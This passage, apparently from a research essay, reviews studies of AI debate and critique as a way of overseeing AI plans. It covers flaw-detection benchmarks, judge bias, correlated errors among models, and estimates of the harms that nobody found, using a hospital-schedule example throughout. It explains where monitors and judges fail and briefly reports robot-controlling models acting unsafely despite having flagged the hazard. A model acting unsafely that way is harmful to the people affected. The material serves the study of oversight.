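| MiniMax M2.5 | 532 | 73.5% | 25.9% | 0.6% |
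| All 19 models | 8,781 | 85.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |

These rates exclude every pair that a model got right twice or wrong twice, so they don't measure how often models find flaws. They do show that a model could explain exactly what was wrong with a design and then prefer that design when it came first. In a debate, this is more a problem of judging designs than of finding their flaws.

None of the 8,781 cases received the label for a different valid flaw. This is unsurprising, because the two versions were nearly identical and the difference between them revealed the flaw. A critic of the hospital schedule has no second schedule to compare it with, identical except that junior surgeons still perform hard operations.

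Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design alone, from 0 to 100, which is closer to the critic's situation. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model that detected the flaw in 38% of pairs and guessed in the rest would do equally well. By the same rough calculation, Opus 5 detected about three quarters of the flaws when it could compare the designs. Every model did worse without the comparison, by 4 to 19 percentage points. When models compared designs, more reasoning time helped, but with diminishing returns, and Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

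Stronger models generally did better on all eight kinds of flaw. Models tended to miss a flaw when the flawed design gave more detail, followed common practice or included a plausible reason for the flawed choice. One model accepted a leak of information because the design openly disclosed it. Another called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the two designs were shown in one order and an excellent solution when the order was reversed. A model could make the same kind of mistake with the hospital schedule, since giving hard operations to the most experienced surgeons is easy to defend as good practice.

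Hints considerably helped Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 of the harder pairs. The models did better when told that one design contained a planted flaw, and better still when told the kind of flaw. A critic told to look for skills that a plan will cause people to lose would probably also find the missing successors more often, but whoever gives that hint must already have thought of the harm.

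### Recognising, voicing and locating a flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and other OpenAI researchers had already found that a model may recognise a flawed answer without stating the flaw in its critique. They also found, as Elasky and colleagues recount, that larger models were better critics but gave answers that were harder to criticise. If the two abilities grow together, making both debaters more capable won't necessarily reduce the number of flaws the critic fails to point out.

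OpenAI's CriticGPT project (2024) applied critiques to computer code, using both bugs that people had inserted and bugs that had occurred naturally. Model-written critiques helped human evaluators in both OpenAI studies, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. The difference between inserted and natural bugs matters because people choose the location and kind of the bugs they insert, so a critic can become good at finding the kinds that people like to insert. Ebadian and colleagues warn that a model trained on their pairs might similarly learn patterns specific to the system that made the edits.

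More recent tests have used both approaches. As Ebadian and colleagues describe them, FLAWS (2025) and PaperAudit-Bench (2026) insert errors into scientific papers, and SPOT (2025) collects real errors that led to published corrections or retractions. Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych (2025) put faulty reasoning into papers and concluded from automatic reviewers' reports that the reviewers failed to detect it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions and labels them with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. It therefore includes weaknesses that no experimenter designed, but the test relies on those reviewers' opinions about which proposals were weak.

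A critic may also detect that something is wrong but be unable to say where. *HINTBench* (2026) covers records of AI agents at work in which the danger comes from the agent's own conduct rather than from an attacker. Several strong models scored above 80 out of 100 at telling risky records from safe ones, but their scores dropped sharply when they had to identify the risky step and the type of risk. Describing the specific types of risk sometimes helped models find the step. A critic that can only say "this record looks risky" is much like the hospital critic that doubts the 400 staffing claims but cannot name a false one.

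### Hazards that the user did not ask about

If an administrator asks only for shorter waiting times, someone has to volunteer the connection to surgical training. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tests a simpler version of this skill. In one of its questions, a parent is thinking of packing melon balls for a ten-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. A good answer warns that melon balls are a choking hazard before suggesting other foods. *SAGE-Eval* turns 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 questions, about 100 for each fact.

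The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed only 58% of the safety facts. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how today's models would do. A model's score was only weakly related to its general capability and the computing power used to train it, and this finding may hold up longer. Most of these models would presumably have given the right answer if the parent had asked directly whether melon balls were dangerous. They had difficulty bringing up the fact when the question was about something else, and a findable harm is easy to overlook for the same reason.

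How often a model has to raise a fact before it counts as reliable is a matter of choice. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a safety curve:

*S(τ) = the fraction of safety facts that the model raises in at least a share τ of the questions about them.*

A model that warned about choking in 95 of 100 questions would pass that fact at τ = 0.9 and fail it at τ = 1. The hospital will probably debate its schedule only once, in one wording, so a critic that raises the missing successors in 95 of 100 wordings would be almost as useful to it as a perfect critic. A critic that raises them in only five would usually be useless, even though it clearly has the necessary knowledge.

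The same paper describes a way to train this skill. The researchers add an instruction to include relevant safety information, then train the model to respond similarly when given only the user's question. They also test the model on harmless questions about the same subjects, to catch models that have only learned to refuse. Debate needs the same check, because a critic that predicted a staff shortage for every schedule would find the real one without helping the judge tell which schedules have a shortage.

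*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) is closer in structure to the hospital example. Its cases combine elements that each look harmless, and the user's request supplies the last piece that makes the combination dangerous. To pass, a model has to work out what will follow if someone carries out the request, as a critic of the schedule would, because it can't rely on recognising an alarming word.

Noticing a hazard does not always stop a model from acting unsafely. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled robots in tasks that contained hazards. In most of the episodes where a model acted unsafely, it had already flagged the hazard in its output or reasoning. On ten tasks, models acted unsafely in 18% of single-turn trials, but in only 8% when the task also offered a safe way to reach the goal. That result is mildly encouraging for a critic that can suggest a remedy, such as reserving some hard operations for junior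 surgeons. However, a robot controller choosing its own action is quite different from a judge weighing someone else's plan.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic's findings improve the verdict. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with stronger models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. The proposer gave an answer and argued for it. In one condition a critic then agreed or disagreed, while in the other, called consultancy, the proposer argued unopposed. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct, which the researchers already knew.

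They scored the judges by macro-F1. An F1 score covers one class of answers, such as the incorrect ones, and rewards a judge both for finding many of them and for being right when it labels an answer incorrect. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The table shows how macro-F1 changed when a critic joined and how often the judge's correct verdicts included its own checks.

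| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
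| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, and the last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge also tended to report the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers present this pattern as a hypothesis.

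The critic's benefit depended on whether it knew something that the judge did not. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough. Debaters in all five pairings had that advantage, solving 60–74% of problems but correctly classifying 76–91% of proposed answers. On the coding problems, adding a second advocate for the answer did not match the effect of a critic, so the benefit did not come simply from using more computation.

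This condition is hard to meet for a single harm. Suppose a critic is far better than the judge at finding double bookings, but neither has ever considered surgical training. The critic then has no advantage on training, however large its average advantage. Even if the critic does ask who will succeed the surgeons, the judge can check the surgeons' ages and duties but not the ten-year forecast.

Most of the critic's benefit came from its opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the openings reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Further rounds therefore seem to be a poor substitute for searching widely before the critic first speaks. Elasky and colleagues point out that later rounds might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

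The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong answers. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. When the critic erred, it more often accepted a faulty answer than invented a fault. These critics were free to agree and had no competitive training, unlike those of Kenton and colleagues, which learned to concede rarely. Critics without such training may err mainly by overlooking faults, while competition makes them more prone to complain.

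### Whether judges notice what is missing

A judge who noticed that both debaters had left something out could ask about it, or at least become less confident. Research on human judgement suggests that people are bad at noticing omissions.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that will not start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The experimenters told both groups in the instructions that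 the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures out of 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches that the shorter tree left out. Students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put only roughly 16 there, a result that Slovic and colleagues summed up as "out of sight, out of mind". They assigned the remaining 31 or so to the branches they could see.

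A second study replicated this result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. Professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully adjust for what was missing.

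Another follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for the underestimate. People might fail to think of the missing causes, file them under a branch that was still visible, or assume that a credible diagram would include everything important. The experiment supported the first explanation most strongly, and unclear categories made the underestimate worse. People had firm expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain, but these did not explain it. So a judge who distrusts the debaters may still be too confident, because distrust doesn't bring the missing causes to mind.

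A debate transcript resembles a shortened fault tree. Suppose the hospital debate covers waiting times, overtime and bookings, and the judge puts the risk of failure from these causes at 10%. If they account for 53.2% of failures, as the visible branches did in the full car diagram, the total risk is 0.10/0.532, or about 19%. A judge who assigned only 16% of failures to other causes would estimate the total risk at 0.10/0.84, or about 12%. The earlier calculation, in which the judge approved the schedule with 82% confidence, assumed that the judge's starting beliefs already allowed correctly for causes missing from the debate. The fault-tree results suggest that a human judge would often be more than 82% confident.

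Showing the judge a longer list of possible causes should help, but Slovic and colleagues also found reason to think that merely discussing an unlikely danger makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite the early recombinant DNA researchers, who raised remote risks of contamination and then saw the public discuss them as if they were not hypothetical. A critic could exploit the same effect by listing frightening but improbable consequences of the schedule.

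These experiments used people, and AI judges may behave differently. The nearest recent comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a different question, whether judges would correct mistaken beliefs after hearing the truth. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterward. Consultancy produced no improvement.

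The weaker AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. People therefore had more to gain from debate, partly because they started with much lower accuracy. In every case, however, one debater had to defend the truth, so the judge never needed to notice something that both debaters had left out.

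One variation did require judges to go beyond what the debaters had said. After a debate about one claim, human judges answered a question about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. The researchers say the benefit of debate carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a judge who hears a good debate about overtime will work out something new about retirement.

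Using several judges might help if one of them thinks of the missing point. A weighted vote raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges reliably improved their accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, while diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. A lone judge who had thought of the surgeons' retirement might therefore be talked out of it by a panel of similar colleagues.

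Judging plans is harder than judging facts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored statistically close to chance.

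Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on a set of pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A judge with this habit would be a poor safeguard for the hospital, because the schedule answers the question about waiting times extremely well and its main fault is unrelated to that question.

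The researchers who supplied the preferences for *TASTE* often disagreed at first. Discussing their disagreements and keeping only strongly held preferences raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%, and further selection produced the 77%. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal. Discussion can correct this if the other person read the proposal properly, but a consideration that none of the researchers thought of would not affect the final preferences. A model that noticed it could even lose credit for disagreeing with them.

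### Harms that the test designers could imagine

An experimenter can only plant flaws that someone has thought of. In *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually planned and wrote the edits, and models from the same family did most of the checks. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the kinds of flaw that Opus 4.6 can think of, but it is little evidence of whether the model can find flaws that would not occur to either of them.

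Suppose 60% of the serious harms in hospital plans are of kinds that test designers include, and a critic finds 90% of these but only 10% of the rest. Its score on the test would be 90%, while its success rate on real plans would be

*0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58,*

or 58%. Nobody can work out the second figure from the first without knowing how many harms the designers failed to imagine. Tests with naturally occurring errors reduce this problem but do not remove it. SPOT can include an error in a published paper only after someone has found it, and *SoundnessBench* can count only weaknesses that affected a reviewer's score. To estimate what every reviewer missed, researchers need a different method, based on how much independent reviewers' findings overlap.

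The rules for building good test questions also tend to exclude delayed harms. Ebadian and colleagues kept a flaw only if a reader could detect it from the text provided. The hospital shortage depends partly on facts that might be absent from the schedule, such as how hard it is to recruit surgeons from elsewhere. *OOD-MMSafe* goes further and discards cases in which the harm depends on speculative future behaviour, keeping those with immediate and unavoidable consequences. This is a sensible way to give each question a definite answer, but it rules out almost any harm that builds up over ten years while people have time to respond.

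Programs and puzzles have answers that a computer can check within seconds. But Ebadian and colleagues note that some choices in research designs may be impossible to settle without running both experiments and comparing the results. They consider their scores an optimistic guide to real supervision, where a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with.

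Researchers could test critics on old plans whose long-term effects are now known. But a language model may have read about those effects during training, and would then be remembering the harm instead of finding it. Changing the names and details would help only if it prevented the model from recognising the case.

A simulation would avoid this problem. A researcher could write rules for how surgeons learn, retire and change jobs, let a proposer design schedules, and run each schedule for ten simulated years. Some schedules would fail in ways the researcher had not foreseen, and the researcher could compare the critic's warnings with what happened. This would test search better than a planted flaw does, because nobody would need to choose the harm in advance. But it could reveal only harms that follow from the rules. If the researcher forgot to include retirement, the simulation would never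 show a shortage of surgeons caused by it, and a critic that predicted one would be marked wrong.

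## Comparisons between models: how often both sides miss the same thing

Experimenters can plant only the flaws they think of. To find omissions that nobody chose in advance, they can give the same question to several models, or to models and people, and look for points that some raise and others leave out. These comparisons also give some idea of how much a debate would gain if the critic were built on a different model from the proposer's.

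### The chance that two critics miss the same harm

Suppose two critics examine the hospital schedule, and each misses a share m of its findable harms. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing what one critic missed does not help to predict what the other missed, and 1 if they always miss the same harms. The share that both miss is

*m² + r × m(1 − m).*

If two critics each miss 40% of the harms, they both miss 16% when their misses are independent and 30% when their misses are correlated at r = 0.6. Identical critics both miss 40%, so the second one adds nothing. Correlation increases the share of harms that both miss by a larger factor when the critics are good. If each misses only 8%, independent critics both miss 0.6%, but critics with r = 0.6 both miss 5%, about eight times as much.

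Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of one model will not write identical critiques, but they can still miss exactly the same harms. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the harms in every critique it writes and the other 40% in none. Two copies then have r = 1, and a hundred copies would find no more harms than one does. If the model instead has a 40% chance of missing each harm in each critique, r is 0 and a handful of critiques will find nearly everything. For two critiques written independently by the same model, r × m(1 − m) is the variance of the miss rate from one harm to another. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the missing successors could easily be among the harms that a model almost never mentions.

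### Arguments that people raise and models do not

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the arguments people and models make. It uses 1,039 short essays by people from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how far it overlapped with others in the same debate. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in its group was equivalent to it or overlapped with it strongly. On a sample of pairs, two human annotators each agreed with the model 93% of the time about which arguments overlapped substantially.

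When the models received only the question, they nearly always made the same argument. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models replied that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

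Kim, Chang and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model now covered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. If each model had covered 52% and their misses had been independent, the five together would have covered about 97%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those made by one person. A pool of models is therefore most likely to leave out the kind of harm that only one adviser in a hospital would think of.

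The models also produced many arguments that the human writers had not. Depending on the model, 40–52% of the varied arguments in the newspaper debates had no close human counterpart. Some of these may be worthless, since the study measured variety and not quality. The human figures probably overstate how varied an ordinary group's arguments would be, because editors invited these writers and may well have picked them for their disagreement.

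The models' supporting reasons converged too. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to give specific cases and concrete measures, while models tended to give general principles and hedged statements. A critic that argues this way might warn of "long-term workforce effects" without working out that nobody will be able to perform the hard operations, which would give the judge very little to check.

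A judge might also discourage unusual objections. Kim, Chang and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators on essays with common and unique arguments. The evaluators favoured the common argument in 59–75% of debates when people had written the essays, and in 62–72% when models had. A debate judge with the same preference would train a critic to leave out rare objections, even ones it could generate. But rare arguments may also be worse on average, and the study cannot separate a bias against them from a fair assessment.

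Scientific peer review is closer to a critic's work, because reviewers look for faults in someone else's research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and in about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

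Part of that gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each compared with about nine in the human reviews. Two AI reviews had three or four matches among about 18 possible pairs of criticisms, while two human reviews had two or three among nearly 80. The AI reviews still overlapped far more, because three or four matches make up most of a list of four.

A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms in a human review, about as many as a second human reviewer did. Three AI reviewers together made 46%, but independent reviewers would have made about 61%. The three commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, so they often looked in the right place but found a different fault. Similarly, a critic reviewing a hospital could examine which surgeons perform the hard operations but object to their overtime.

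### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Most measurements of r come from models that answer questions or judge other models' answers, where a miss is a wrong verdict rather than an unmentioned harm. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It counted a label as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If two critics had this correlation and each missed 40% of harms, both would miss the same harm about 25% of the time.

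All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli summarises the loss with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a correlated panel is worth:

*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).*

For nine judges and r = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

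The strongest models may make the most similar judgments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For pairs of a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07.

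An earlier study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. The 60% figure is not a value of r, because it leaves out how often both models were wrong. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models.

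Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more directly. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore measured

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),*

using the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. Models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This could make matters worse in a debate, because a judge that resembles the proposer may be inclined to accept the same incomplete plan.

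The evidence on whether a different company's model helps is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to check product descriptions, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But on their main test, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for pairs of frontier models from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Gemini models (0.40). In their data, a difference in capability reduced the correlation much more than a difference in maker.

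A less capable critic misses more harms, however. When the two miss rates differ, the share that both miss becomes

*m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).*

Suppose the first critic misses 40% of the harms. If a second frontier critic also misses 40%, and its misses correlate with the first critic's at r = 0.56, both will miss 29%. If the second critic is instead a weaker model that misses 60%, with r = 0.07, both will miss 26%. The weaker critic is the better partner here, but it would lose this advantage if it missed about 70%.

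Another question about open-ended writing is whether models lack the less common ideas or just produce them rarely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and described two clusters of responses, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses, but many rarer images also appeared, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and prompting for variety reliably made responses more varied.

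Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study lacked a human comparison and that its similarity threshold was too easy to pass. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs with clearly different ideas exceeded it because they answered the same prompt. The models do concentrate on one idea, but they can give others when asked, which is encouraging for findable harms. However, much of the variety beyond the most common metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one response. Responses that gave only one metaphor used the river 85% of the time, and a critic with a tight word limit also has to settle on one idea.

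### Estimating the harms that nobody found

The overlap between two lists can give an estimate of what is missing from both. Suppose two reviewers separately list 20 and 18 harms in the hospital schedule, and 12 harms are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the harms in the schedule, then 18 harms are 60% of the total:

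*estimated total = 20 × 18 / 12 = 30.*

Together the reviewers found 26 harms (20 + 18 − 12), so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is just as likely to find a harm the first reviewer missed as one the first reviewer found. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the schedule has 50 harms, and neither reviewer would ever consider 20 of them. Working independently on the other 30, they could produce the same lists of 20 and 18 harms, with 12 in common. The method would still estimate four unfound harms, but the true number would be 24.

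Across all 50 harms, the correlation between these reviewers' misses is about 0.41, almost the same as the 0.39 that Kohli measured between judges. An ordinary correlation can therefore hide most of the remaining harms. If copies of one model produced the two lists, a large overlap mainly shows that the model is consistent.

Some errors instead reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too high. An invented harm will usually appear on only one list, and two descriptions of the same harm may look like different harms. The estimate also requires reviewers to write their lists before they see each other's, so it does not work on objections that a critic makes after reading the proposer's case.

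Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, applied a many-reviewer version of this method to reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where two separate committees had reviewed some of the same papers. They estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that would eventually come up if more reviewers from the same pool were added. Most of the issues (81%) were mentioned by only one reviewer. They also used a model to check the concrete criticisms, and it classified 18% as clearly refuted by the paper under review, so the estimated total includes some faults that do not exist.

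Even a perfect estimate of this kind would count only the harms that this pool of reviewers would raise if it were large enough. If no surgeon, manager or model in the pool would ever ask who will be operating in ten years, the estimate leaves out the lack of successors. For delayed harms, the estimate is most useful as a warning that the search is incomplete. Many findings that appear on only one list are good evidence of this, but a small estimated remainder is weak evidence that the search is finished.

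### Whether later turns add new arguments

Debaters could make up for similar opening statements by finding new points later. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested this by having three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debate for two rounds whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything said in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median was 0.068.

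The second round may still have helped. On one dataset, agents that could read the earlier arguments reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not. Hearing a familiar point again can change a verdict without introducing a new harm.

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) studied longer debates between models from four companies, using 71 motions from a university debating championship. Lai matched each argument with the most similar one from an earlier turn. The similarity between matched arguments rose over the eight turns, partly because later arguments had more earlier ones to be matched with. Telling the models to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off reduced the similarity in all six languages tested.

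A high score on this measure can also mean that a debater is answering an earlier point, as debaters should. Still, a separate model gave somewhat lower quality ratings to debates with higher similarity scores. Requiring a new affected group in each turn might well lead a critic to consider junior surgeons, but it might also produce a list of far-fetched victims.

Exchanges between copies of one model can correct mistakes. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, examined 6,925 debates, each between three copies of a model. Compared with the initial majority answer, debate changed 804 answers from wrong to right and 251 from right to wrong. These were multiple-choice questions, however, so the debaters had the right answer in front of them from the start. The debaters in the hospital case have no list of options to show them that nobody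 will be trained to replace the senior surgeons.

Combining different models produces more open disagreement. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, asked pairs of models to debate political and social questions. When instructed to challenge each other, pairs from different families reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for pairs of the same model. Yet in every arrangement, models ended with the option they had started with more than 92% of the time. This matters less in a debate with a judge, who only needs to hear the objection. But a critic can disagree with every point the proposer makes without raising anything the proposer left out.

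Adding participants may be a better use of computation than adding rounds. On a set of mathematics problems, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy rose unevenly from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six, while more rounds gave no steady improvement. Consistent with this, Elasky and colleagues found that critics help the judge mostly through their opening statements. A designer with a fixed amount of computation should probably collect several opening critiques before the debate and use less computation on later turns.

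### Mixing models, roles, sources and people

The measured gains from mixing are real but smaller than independent reviewers would provide:

| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model family to five (Kim, Chang and colleagues) | Share of people's main arguments covered | 50–55% | 73.9% |
| One AI reviewer to three from different companies (Kim, Yoon and colleagues) | Share of human criticisms covered | 26.9% | 46.3% |
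| A second human reviewer to an AI reviewer (Kim, Yoon and colleagues) | Share of a human reviewer's criticisms covered | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| Six frontier judges to the same six plus five open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | Accuracy of the majority vote | 90.0% | 91.5% |

Some of the improvement in the first two rows may come from quantity, because five models wrote five times as many essays as one, and three reviewers made about three times as many criticisms. In the last row, the additional judges doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The three most accurate frontier judges did better without any other judges, at 93.3%. In a majority vote, worse judges can outvote a good one. Weak contributors do much less harm to a search for harms, because one valid objection is enough if someone can tell it from the false alarms.

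None of these studies followed a decision through to its outcome. The human arguments and criticisms in the first three rows are what people thought of at the time, so a model could cover all of them and still miss a harm that those people overlooked. A model that correctly predicted a shortage ten years ahead would also get no credit if no person had written the same thing. The studies show how much reviewers' attention overlaps, but we can only infer that their misses overlap in the same way for delayed harms. The overlap could well be greater for delayed harms, because everyone has had less practice connecting a plan to its distant effects.

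Giving one model several roles seems to be the weakest form of mixing. Ji found that the sceptic, advocate and expert made strongly correlated errors, especially the advocate and expert. Rewriting the sceptic's instructions improved accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points in two comparisons, though the first result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of rewrites tried. The panel got 49 of the 120 test items wrong under every set of instructions.

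Giving agents different information could help even if they all use the same model. Ji's three agents all read the same evidence, so none of them had new facts to share with the others. *ScholarPeer* (2026) has its agents search the literature and question the paper they are reviewing, and repeated runs follow slightly different paths. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with at most 0.25 for other automated systems and 0.43 for human committees. A hospital could give one critic the waiting lists, another the surgeons' ages and a third the records of who performed which operations. The third critic would be much more likely to notice that junior surgeons had stopped getting hard cases.

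Human reviewers appear to find problems that additional models do not. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models and specialists to list the limitations of research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the specialists named different, complementary ones. In a case study in *PRISM* (2026), four human reviewers together produced 14 valid criticisms of a paper and a single AI reviewer also produced 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the human criticisms concerned experimental design, while the AI reviewer focused more on where the method would fail.

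*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared ways to select studies for a literature review. It counted 316 relevant records across nine sets of results. Seven of these records each appeared in only one set, and people had produced that set in all seven cases. Nobody could count the relevant records missing from all nine sets, because the reviewers confirmed relevance only for records that someone had put forward.

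Human and AI reviewers each find faults that the other group misses. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and specialists judged 82% of those to be correct. The specialists rated these criticisms highly significant somewhat less often than the ones that people had also made. A mixed panel would therefore probably find a wider range of faults than either group alone, although this evidence is about faults in papers that already existed.

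People add fewer new objections if they consult the same models first. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and the number of new problems a third reviewer added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. In the same two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by AI overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so either the detector misses some AI use or something else is making reviews more alike. A hospital that wants its surgeons to widen the search for harms should ask for their objections before showing them what the models wrote.

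## The record of real searches: software flaws found and delayed harms missed

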